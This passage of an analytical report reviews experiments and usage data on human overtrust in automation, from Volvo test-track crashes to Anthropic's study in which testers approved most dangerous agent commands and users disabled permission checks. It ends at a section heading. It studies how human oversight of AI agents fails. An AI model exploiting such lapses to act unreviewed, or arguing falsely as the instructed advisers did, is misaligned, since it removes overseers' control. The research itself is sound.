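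This trade-off is Bainbridge's irony in measurable form, but it may not hold everywhere. Jamieson and Skraaning did not find it when they tested professional operators in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict how people will perform in a reasonably complex system. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and they regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable.

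Unlike participants in a laboratory, a nuclear control-room crew trains for faults, follows written procedures and divides the monitoring among several people. Any of these might protect the crew when automation fails. A driver alone in a car, or a developer alone with an agent, has less of that protection, so the pooled results may describe them better than they describe the crew. This is a guess about which differences matter, but the control-room findings are a good reason not to assume that numbers from a laboratory task apply in a complicated workplace.

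### Rare things are easy to miss without any machine

Some missed failures may have little to do with automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a laboratory version of luggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When people seldom find anything, they stop searching sooner and more readily answer that nothing is there. Haste explains part of the effect. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people take back an answer they had just given, the effect almost vanished, although in later experiments with harder searches, some of it remained.

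No machine had marked these pictures as clear, so trust in automation can't explain the misses. A supervisor who distrusts her machine would still be prone to the effect if the machine seldom failed. Warning the developer about her agent might lower her trust, but dangerous prompts would be as rare as before, so she would still be prone to missing them.

The 1993 experiment suggests that rarity alone doesn't explain why people miss failures, because the people with the weak constant routine had more failures to find than the people with the changing one. The single-failure experiment is harder to interpret. Its failure came after 25 quiet minutes, so the decline it found could come from the rarity of the failure, from boredom, or from the evidence people had by then that the machine works.

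### Following a robot out of a building

In the gauge experiments, people failed to notice that a machine had gone wrong. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), some people saw a robot get lost but followed it anyway.

Each participant first followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The researchers did not tell participants what the study was about, and a hidden team member controlled the robot. The robot led some people straight to the room, but with others it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one.

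While the participants were in the room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing with white "arms" to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a doorway in the other direction, which had exit signs above it. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, though half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

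Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers in total, which appears to include those in smaller trials with more blatant faults. In some cases the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. People began to question its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room with furniture blocking the way.

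When asked afterwards why they had followed the robot, most said they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to lead people astray. In Lee and See's terms, they were relying on its purpose and discounting its performance. The label on its side probably encouraged this. The developer's overtrust came after weeks of good results, but these people overtrusted the robot after seeing it perform badly for a few minutes.

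It is debatable how foolish people were to follow the robot. Someone who opens a door onto smoke doesn't know where the fire is, and might reasonably expect a robot built for evacuations to have that information. The robot had got lost on the way to a conference room, but that didn't necessarily mean it would fail to find an exit. People may also have suspected that the fire was staged, in which case they would have seen no danger in following the robot.

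Still, the robot clearly influenced them. According to Georgia Tech's account, people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit and leave the way they came in, so some participants would probably have taken the familiar doorway without the robot. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. In earlier simulation-based studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If the smoke and the alarm explain the difference, people may be least willing to act on what they know about a machine when that knowledge matters most.

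### Volvo's test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers. The crash figures come from two of these, with 76 drivers. For *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues went through the video recordings from those two experiments almost frame by frame.

Each driver spent 30 minutes at the wheel of a Volvo XC90, supervising it as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a rural test track near Gothenburg. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation, which allowed the researchers to make it highly reliable. They had told the drivers to supervise the car all the time, as in normal driving, and to step in whenever necessary. They had also explained that the automation had limits and given examples of what it could not handle, including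 potholes and objects in the lane. Sixteen drivers read this in written instructions, and the other 60 had more detailed classroom training.

Drivers who looked away from the road for too long or too often got a message on the instrument display, and stronger reminders if they ignored it. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they took them off for more than five seconds.

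After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and an object was visible in the lane about 200 metres ahead. It was either a garbage bag or a balloon made to look like a stationary car. The vehicle in front then hid the object. About three seconds before the Volvo would reach it, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed it. The Volvo did not brake, steer or give any warning. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the object, although they were looking at it.

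| | Hit the car | Hit the bag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands not required on the wheel | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

About 27% of drivers hit the car and 28% hit the bag. These similar rates rule out the possibility that drivers saw the bag was harmless and decided it wasn't worth avoiding. Drivers first showed surprise about 8.5 seconds before reaching the car, compared with 6.5 seconds for the bag, but they didn't steer significantly earlier for the car.

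Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel didn't help either. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to do so crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the other 46 (26%). In the experiment that compared the two conditions directly, the typical driver who had to hold the wheel began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for the typical driver who didn't have to, a difference that could easily be chance. Pipkorn and colleagues point out that the result applies to an obstacle straight ahead. Hands on the wheel might well help if a car drifted out of its lane or steered the wrong way.

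After the event, the drivers rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Trust was high for 46 drivers, low for 26 and in between for four. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group. If trust were unrelated to crashing, the chance of this would be about 1 in 400,000.

Both groups seem to have noticed a problem at about the same time, since the typical driver in each first showed surprise between seven and eight seconds before the object. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before the object (37 metres away at 70 km/h), and the typical high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before it (21 metres away).

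A third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, nearly half never began to steer, and none of them braked. In interviews or questionnaires after the drive, 95% said they had expected the automation to act, although the researchers had told them it could not deal with such objects. This fits the predictive-processing account, in which a driver who expects the car to brake lets an obstacle loom larger before acting. The prevalence effect explains it less well, because these drivers had spotted the object they were supposed to be looking for.

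Twenty-five of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object, and these drivers steered at about the same time as the low-trust drivers. They seem to have shown surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference was too small to pass Pipkorn and colleagues' strict statistical test. A driver who trusts the car too much may still have time to avoid a crash if she realises early that something is wrong.

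The main weakness of the trust ratings is that drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit something may take her failure to act as a sign that she trusted the car, and one who swerved in time may remember doubts she never had. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe trust and crashing as associated, without claiming that one caused the other.

Hindsight is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Cameras recorded where drivers looked during the half hour before the object appeared, when nobody could know who would crash. About 70% of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead. Experiments that changed drivers' trust or the driving system also provide evidence. Moritz Körber, Eva Baseler and Klaus Bengler gave people information that raised or lowered their trust before a simulator drive, and found more collisions in the high-trust group. In another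 simulator study, adaptive cruise control failed without warning when the vehicle ahead braked. Its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who had never expected it to brake for them.

### When doing nothing is right

A driver who doesn't intervene as her car approaches an obstacle may be making a sensible choice. In *Do you trust me?*, Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) tested 36 people in a car that imitated conditional automation (SAE Level 3), in which the driver need not watch the road but must take over when the system asks. After about two hours on public roads, the participants went onto a test track, where a vehicle ahead moved or braked to reveal a cardboard box in the lane. The car avoided the box by braking or swerving on its own, starting about 78 metres away.

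Only two of the 34 people with usable video intervened. About a third reached for the steering wheel, and the rest let the car act on its own. Intervening could have made things worse. In earlier simulator studies, some drivers who took over during an evasive manoeuvre left their lane or hit the obstacle.

These drivers behaved much like the ones who crashed in the Volvo, but they were right to expect the car to act. At about 70 km/h, the car in the American study began to act roughly four seconds before it would have reached the box. A driver who had learned to expect that would have no clear sign of trouble in the Volvo until about the same point, and then only three or four seconds to change her mind. The comparison isn't exact, because the Volvo drivers had been told to supervise the car and the others had not. Britten and colleagues had also told their participants that an experimenter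 in the back seat could take control in an unsafe situation, so some of them may have been trusting the experimenter as much as the car.

### How trust falls and recovers

In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 people in a driving simulator to rate their trust eight times in each 15-minute drive to track how it changed, whereas the Volvo drivers rated theirs only once. The simulator imitated conditional automation on a motorway, and people could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove. The participants learned nothing in advance about the system's limits.

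The first drive was sunny and the car performed very reliably. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their payment depended on how the second drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second, on a scale of 1 to 7. Participants took over about three times per drive, up from once, and looked at the tablet 27% of the time, down from 42%.

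So people can lower their trust at the right time when a danger is obvious, and their behaviour changes accordingly. The study cannot separate the effects of the rain, the drifting and the money, because all three were introduced together and everyone did the easy drive first. None of these changes resembles a corner case in which the car looks and feels the same as always.

In the third drive the car failed outright, swerving into the next lane twice for about 20 seconds each time, either early or late in the drive. The researchers expected an early failure to reduce trust more, because people who had driven longer would understand the system better and so be less troubled by a failure. But trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and by 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

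Among the drivers whose car failed early, trust dropped immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and had fully recovered by the later ratings. These drivers spent more time watching the road when the car failed, but this increase disappeared as quickly as it came, and by the end of the drive they watched the road about as much as they had at the start.

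Ebinger and colleagues see this as a sign that trust closely follows the system's performance, and they worry that drivers lose the benefits of automation while their trust recovers. But trust may also have recovered too soon. Nobody had told these drivers why the car swerved or that the fault had been fixed. The car had failed twice in a quarter of an hour and had since run without trouble for only about ten minutes. If it kept failing at random at that rate, it would still have about a one in four chance of going ten minutes without a failure. If the fault appeared only in a particular situation, those ten minutes would be even weaker evidence that the problem was gone.

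Lee and See describe this pattern for an acute failure. A driver whose car has a lasting weakness could regain full trust well before the car fails again.

A change in trust also may not make someone better at catching mistakes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite an experiment by Merritt and others in which people adjusted their trust as an automatic aid's reliability changed, but those adjustments did not significantly predict who noticed its failures. Ebinger's study can't show how well falling trust prepares people for a failure that is easy to miss, because its drivers could hardly overlook a car swerving into the next lane.

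### What a laboratory can't easily reproduce

Laboratory experiments often include frequent failures because experimenters need enough of them to measure anything. In the 1993 gauge experiment, even the better routine missed a malfunction about once every five minutes. Zhang and colleagues had students judge whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with suggestions from an automatic aid. The "high-reliability" aid was right 82% of the time, so it was wrong about 72 times in a session of 400 trials, which took about an hour. The students also got feedback after each trial. A user of such an aid soon learns that it makes mistakes, unlike a driver whose car fails once in several years.

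The same study shows how easily the most trusting people can drop out of the data. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of their 36 participants because those four were wrong more than half the time on hard shapes when the good aid gave bad advice. They took this as a sign that the four were not really doing the task. They may have been right, and the exclusion is defensible in a study of how efficiently people use advice. But people who followed a usually reliable adviser without checking would have produced the same results.

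Sessions are also short. Half an hour in the Volvo was enough for 28% of drivers to crash, but the experiments don't show whether a year of daily use would make people more complacent or more aware of the car's weaknesses. Even the short-term effect of partial automation on where drivers look is disputed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting a marked increase in glances away from the road and others not.

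People in experiments know that someone is watching them. This may make them more careful than usual, or less careful if they assume that the researchers would never let them come to harm. In Ebinger's experiment, a voice also asked participants about their trust every couple of minutes. Drivers aren't normally asked this, and the extra reason to think about trust could have made participants quicker to notice a change in the car.

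The hardest limit to get around is that a rare event can surprise each person only once. Someone who has met a bag in the road after the car ahead changed lanes will be ready for the next one, so researchers get one useful observation per participant. They also can't test the same driver with high trust and then with low trust, so they have to compare different people, who may differ in other ways. With 76 drivers, the margin of error around the 28% crash rate runs from about 19% to 39%.

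Making corner cases more realistically rare would make such experiments much more expensive. In the worked example of the AI agent, a user met a corner case about once in 500 uses. At 50 uses a day, an experimenter would have to employ one person for ten working days to observe one corner case, and would need 760 days of work to collect as many observations as Volvo got from 76 half-hour drives.

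## Experiments with people using AI advisers and agents

Rare failures are much easier to stage in software than on a test track, because an experimenter can change the text of one prompt in the middle of someone's work and repeat this with a thousand people. AI advisers and agents also differ from gauges and cars in ways that could affect trust. They give reasons for their proposals, they can argue when someone doubts them, and checking their work often takes as much knowledge as doing it.

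### Better advice and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to test whether people work less when the advice they get is better. Each recruiter read 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which choices were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy. Some worked alone, and the rest got recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions stated how good their AI was.

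The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without any. These are the averages for the 32, after Dell'Acqua's statistical adjustments:

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed more of its advice. But they took about as long as recruiters with no AI, so "falling asleep" may be too strong a description. The weaker AI made recruiters spend longer, perhaps because they had to work out whether to believe it.

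The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is thin. The difference between scores of 75% and 74% could easily be chance. On a second score, which also counted how confident recruiters were, those with the weaker AI did better by a margin of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. He also points out that, besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some".

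The recruiters had little chance to learn the difference for themselves. Only eight of the practice applications came with AI advice, so a typical recruiter would have seen one mistake from the better AI and two from the weaker one. The experiment mainly shows how people respond to a description of an AI, and shows much less about how they respond to its record.

As a rough estimate from the averages, recruiters with the 85% AI followed about half of its wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of its right ones. Those with the 75% AI followed only about 5% of the wrong ones but rejected nearly a third of the right ones. The 5% is based on rounded figures and could easily be 10% or more. Still, the gap fits Dell'Acqua's view that people scrutinise a better adviser less. It may also arise because a better AI makes mistakes only on the harder applications, which recruiters would get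 wrong too.

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. A right decision about a candidate is worth 1 to a recruiter. She can accept what the AI implies, or find out the truth through effort that subtracts *C* from that value. She investigates only if the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the AI leaves her 80% sure about every candidate, she investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she stops investigating and gets 5% wrong. She is better off, because her average net value rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but her employer now has some bad hires.

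In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the truth, but in the experiment, recruiters working alone were right 72% of the time. More effort from such recruiters may not improve on an AI that is right 85% of the time. Collins concludes that people should stay out of prediction tasks like this one.

Where people can catch an AI's mistakes, an employer could pay them to keep checking. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that this gets more expensive as AI gets more reliable. For example, if each check takes $1 worth of effort and always finds any mistake, a reward for each mistake found has to exceed $10 to make checking worthwhile when the AI is wrong once in 10 times, and $1,000 when it is wrong once in 1,000.

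### When an adviser with a good record is wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser's advice after seeing how often it has been right. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, the language model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student, and students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, which about half of the students had gotten wrong.

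Students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question 95% of the time if the adviser had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. When its fifth answer was false, the adviser with the perfect record persuaded 96% of students, and the one with the mixed record persuaded 71%. About 40% would have switched by chance, because Jones and colleagues had chosen a question that each student felt unsure about.

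It is reasonable to believe an adviser who has been right four times out of four about something you don't know. The 61% is harder to defend, because each question had only two possible answers, so an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, provided you choose the other answer.

These students could at least see the adviser's record. Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when people got feedback, advisers with a good record persuaded them 67% of the time and advisers with a bad record 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a reliable difference, so people could not tell from the conversations alone which adviser deserved their trust.

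Trust also started high. On the first question, before the adviser had any record, students gave up a correct answer on its advice 61% of the time, although they had felt very sure about the early questions. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly started out trusting the adviser and lost trust when they saw it make mistakes, rather than coming to trust a good one over time. The developer may also have trusted the agent from the start, at least partly. Her behaviour would have been the same whether her six good weeks created her trust or merely gave her no reason to lose it.

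GPT-4.5 was trying to persuade these students and was allowed to say false things. An ordinary assistant may argue for its mistakes less skilfully. Four questions also give people a much shorter track record to judge than months of use would.

In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) studied how the form of a chatbot's help affects later mistakes, comparing a chatbot that explained how to do a task, one that only gave the answer, and one that did both. In a later summary, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot then gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

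Spatola's finding is close to the developer's case because the reliance came before the error. But the link between reliance and missed errors is less certain than the effect of the format, because people who found the task hard would probably have relied on the chatbot more and might have missed the errors even without it.

Help from AI may also weaken the skill people need to notice a mistake. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true, sometimes with a chatbot's help. They were much more accurate with the chatbot. But in each session they also judged items alone, both before using the chatbot and afterwards, and their accuracy on the new items they judged afterwards fell faster from week to week than their accuracy beforehand. This resembles the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

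### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group got suggestions without errors, while the other got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors.

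AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Doctors who received the errors scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and their first choice of diagnosis was right 18.3 percentage points less often. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three affected cases, the gap in those cases would have been about 23 points.

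Training, medical knowledge and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT did not fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. AI-Rx attributes the gap to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to AI. The trial therefore shows only that doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, not whether they would have done better without AI. It is also weak evidence about rare failures, because half the cases contained an error.

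### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

The largest experiment on this question tested the same decision the developer makes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired them through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

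Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an automatic check that can block an agent's actions. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

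Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the classifier alone.

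Testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like the developer's shift from reading prompts to glancing at them, but it happened faster.

The fall has several possible causes. Testers may have grown tired, or got into the habit of clicking "approve", which can happen without any opinion about the agent. They may have come to trust the agent after fifty harmless requests. Or they may have stopped looking for problems because they never found any, which is known as the prevalence effect. The experiment can't separate these causes, but another one could. A break should help if people are tired, a prompt that looks different should interrupt a habit, and news that the agent failed elsewhere should lower trust without affecting the other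 causes.

The comparison may also be uneven, because the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic's article doesn't say whether its timing was random. If it wasn't, the late group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly, since they are more likely to reach fifty prompts.

Whatever caused the fall accounts for only a small part of the failure. Testers already approved about five out of six dangerous commands early in a session, when the agent had hardly any track record, so complacency that grew during the session can't explain those approvals. Some testers may have brought the habit of approving commands from their own work with agents, and some may not have recognised the danger. Others may have recognised it but not cared, because they were in a test environment with none of their own data at risk. The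 developer has far more reason to read the commands when she is working on her own project.

It is still unclear how much more carefully people read when the data is their own, and the experiment's 13.6% is a poor estimate of the difference. The testers had nothing to lose, but they knew someone was evaluating them, and nobody has measured how far these influences cancel out.

Seeing 50 harmless prompts in a row would not justify approving the next one unread if real data were at risk. Someone who started with no idea how often an agent proposes something dangerous should still put the chance that the next prompt is dangerous at about 1 in 52. With the figures in the worked example, a 2-minute check of that prompt would save about 17 minutes on average.

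Anthropic published the result to support a product change. From 14 August 2026, the classifier would replace permission prompts by default for many users, so the company had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which is reassuring. But the article doesn't include the list of commands or an explanation of how Anthropic chose them, and the classifier would have an advantage if they were the kind its designers had in mind. The article also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

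These doubts apply more to the 89% figure than to the 13.6% figure. Even if the test favoured the classifier, 910 testers still approved a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous. The developer's mistake was harder to spot than theirs because her prompt looked the same as the safe ones before it. A person who reads every word of such a prompt may still approve it, and so may a classifier that doesn't know which database the name refers to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

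### When people rely too little

Dell'Acqua's recruiters also rejected good advice. Those with the perfect AI were told how accurate it was and saw it get all eight practice cases right, yet they wrongly overruled it about 15% of the time. Those with the 85% accurate AI would have done better by following it every time, since their changes lowered accuracy to 74%.

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) explains that people may rely too little on AI because they overestimate their own ability or have seen a machine make mistakes. Psychologists call the tendency to reject accurate advice from a machine "algorithm aversion".

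In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed both errors in quiz tournaments where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. The tournaments tested two kinds of reliance. On some questions, an AI could answer by itself, and a wrong answer could lose its team points. A team that lost confidence in an AI could mute it for the rest of the game. On other questions, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw suggestions from two AIs before making the final decision.

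Muting the AI helped eight of the nine teams, but the teams seldom muted at the best time. In hindsight, 73% of decisions to mute came too late and 18% came too early, the early ones by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty. One AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a question about Christ, after a clue that mentioned a man in a multi-coloured top hat. Its team immediately asked to mute it. That might have been right, but muting an AI for a whole game because of one absurd answer also loses the answers it would have got right.

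On the questions they answered together, teams' own first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. They failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. Gor and colleagues conclude that experts underrely on AI more often than they overrely on it.

That conclusion depends on the study's definition of over-reliance, which covers only teams that abandon a right answer of their own. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, but most of those mistakes don't count as over-reliance because the team had no right answer to abandon. A user who approves a command without forming an opinion of it wouldn't count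 as over-relying either. The study is good evidence about people who form their own view before asking an AI, but weaker evidence about people who only approve what it proposes.

The quiz players also had much better conditions for learning than the developer has. The AIs were often wrong, with accuracies from 30% to 80%, and players could see how they performed. Over the rounds, teams improved from 27% to 75% at choosing the right answer when their two AIs disagreed.

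### What pushes people towards each error

*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when its answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong. For Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the effect of experience also depended on how accurate the AI was. Compared with recruiters who had no AI, those with little hiring experience gained 17 percentage points from the perfect AI, while more experienced ones gained 11. With the 75% AI, the experienced recruiters seemed to gain more than the less experienced ones, apparently because they thought for themselves.

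People are more likely to rely too little on an AI when they are confident in their own answer. In Jones's first experiment, the more confident students were at the start, the less often the adviser changed their minds. Support from another AI can make this worse. When one of the two AIs in the quiz supported a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A glaring mistake can also lead people to rely too little on a system, especially if they can only use it or turn it off.

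People are more likely to rely too much on AI when they have no answer to compare with the AI's, when checking takes effort, and when they don't find out afterwards whether the AI was right. Their own impressions are a poor substitute for that feedback. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) cites a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved since then, but users still judge them largely by impression.

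Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models often state false things in the same confident tone as true ones, so their wording gives little sign of an error. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Permission prompts combine several of these conditions. The agent proposes a command before the user has thought about what it should do, reading the command properly takes effort, and a harmless outcome doesn't show whether the agent checked anything. The developer might think more carefully if, before seeing the agent's command, she had to name the database she expected to lose. But she would have to do this dozens of times a day, and on the old laptop she would always be right, so after a few weeks she would probably type the name without thinking.

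## What records and interviews show about everyday use

Records of everyday use cover people doing their own work and driving to their own jobs over weeks or months. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, worked on a project that wasn't theirs, and the drivers in the Volvo had only half an hour's experience with the car. The records are good evidence of what people do and how it changes, but the reasons usually have to be guessed.

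### How developers supervise an agent as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. Among people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

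Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work from a user's message until the agent stops.

Experienced users interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this is because experienced users supervise differently. A new user checks each action at the prompt, so she seldom needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong, which the company calls a form of "active monitoring". But the same figures would also fit people who have stopped looking at most of what the agent does and interrupt only when a problem is too obvious to miss. Although the rate nearly doubles, experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving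 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the figures under a heading that they "don't intervene much more often".

Interruptions could rise even if people supervised no more closely than before. A user who dislikes a command can refuse it when prompts are on but has to interrupt it when they are off, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Interrupting is a poor substitute for refusing when an action is as quick and final as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

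It is also unclear how much individual users changed. Anyone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some people may only have been adjusting the settings to their preferences.

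Some of the added trust may be deserved. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic employees doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. That may well be true of ordinary work but not of corner cases.

Anthropic found a related pattern among customers who build their own agents on its models. It counted tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

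A complex task isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A programmer can throw away a bad compiler, while a single command can delete a database. So these figures don't show that people are absent when the stakes are high. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million tool calls. Claude made all these classifications from the context of single tool calls. Anthropic also can't see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later.

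### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. The company sees the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a user catches dangerous prompts. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, one of which is dangerous. One user rejects 30 at random, so she has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one. The other rejects the dangerous one and 29 others that she dislikes. Both approve 97% of prompts. The experiment with 1,053 testers could tell such users apart because Anthropic knew which command was dangerous, but in everyday use nobody has marked the dangerous ones.

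The rejected plans suggest that people pay attention to some of what the agent shows them. A plan comes once, before the work begins, and covers what to build and how, which users have opinions about. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger either.

*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate set of coding sessions by real users. People interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but corrected it after about 46% of their requests. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code. These users were clearly looking at the results, but a correction comes too late for an action that can't be undone.

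Many actions never trigger a permission prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Some of these rules allowed every command. Many more allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

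A user who sets a rule like this decides once, probably on an ordinary day, what to trust, and the rule stays in force when her circumstances change. Someone who allows Python because she is tired of approving test runs may not realise how much else she has allowed.

### Telling selective supervision from inattention

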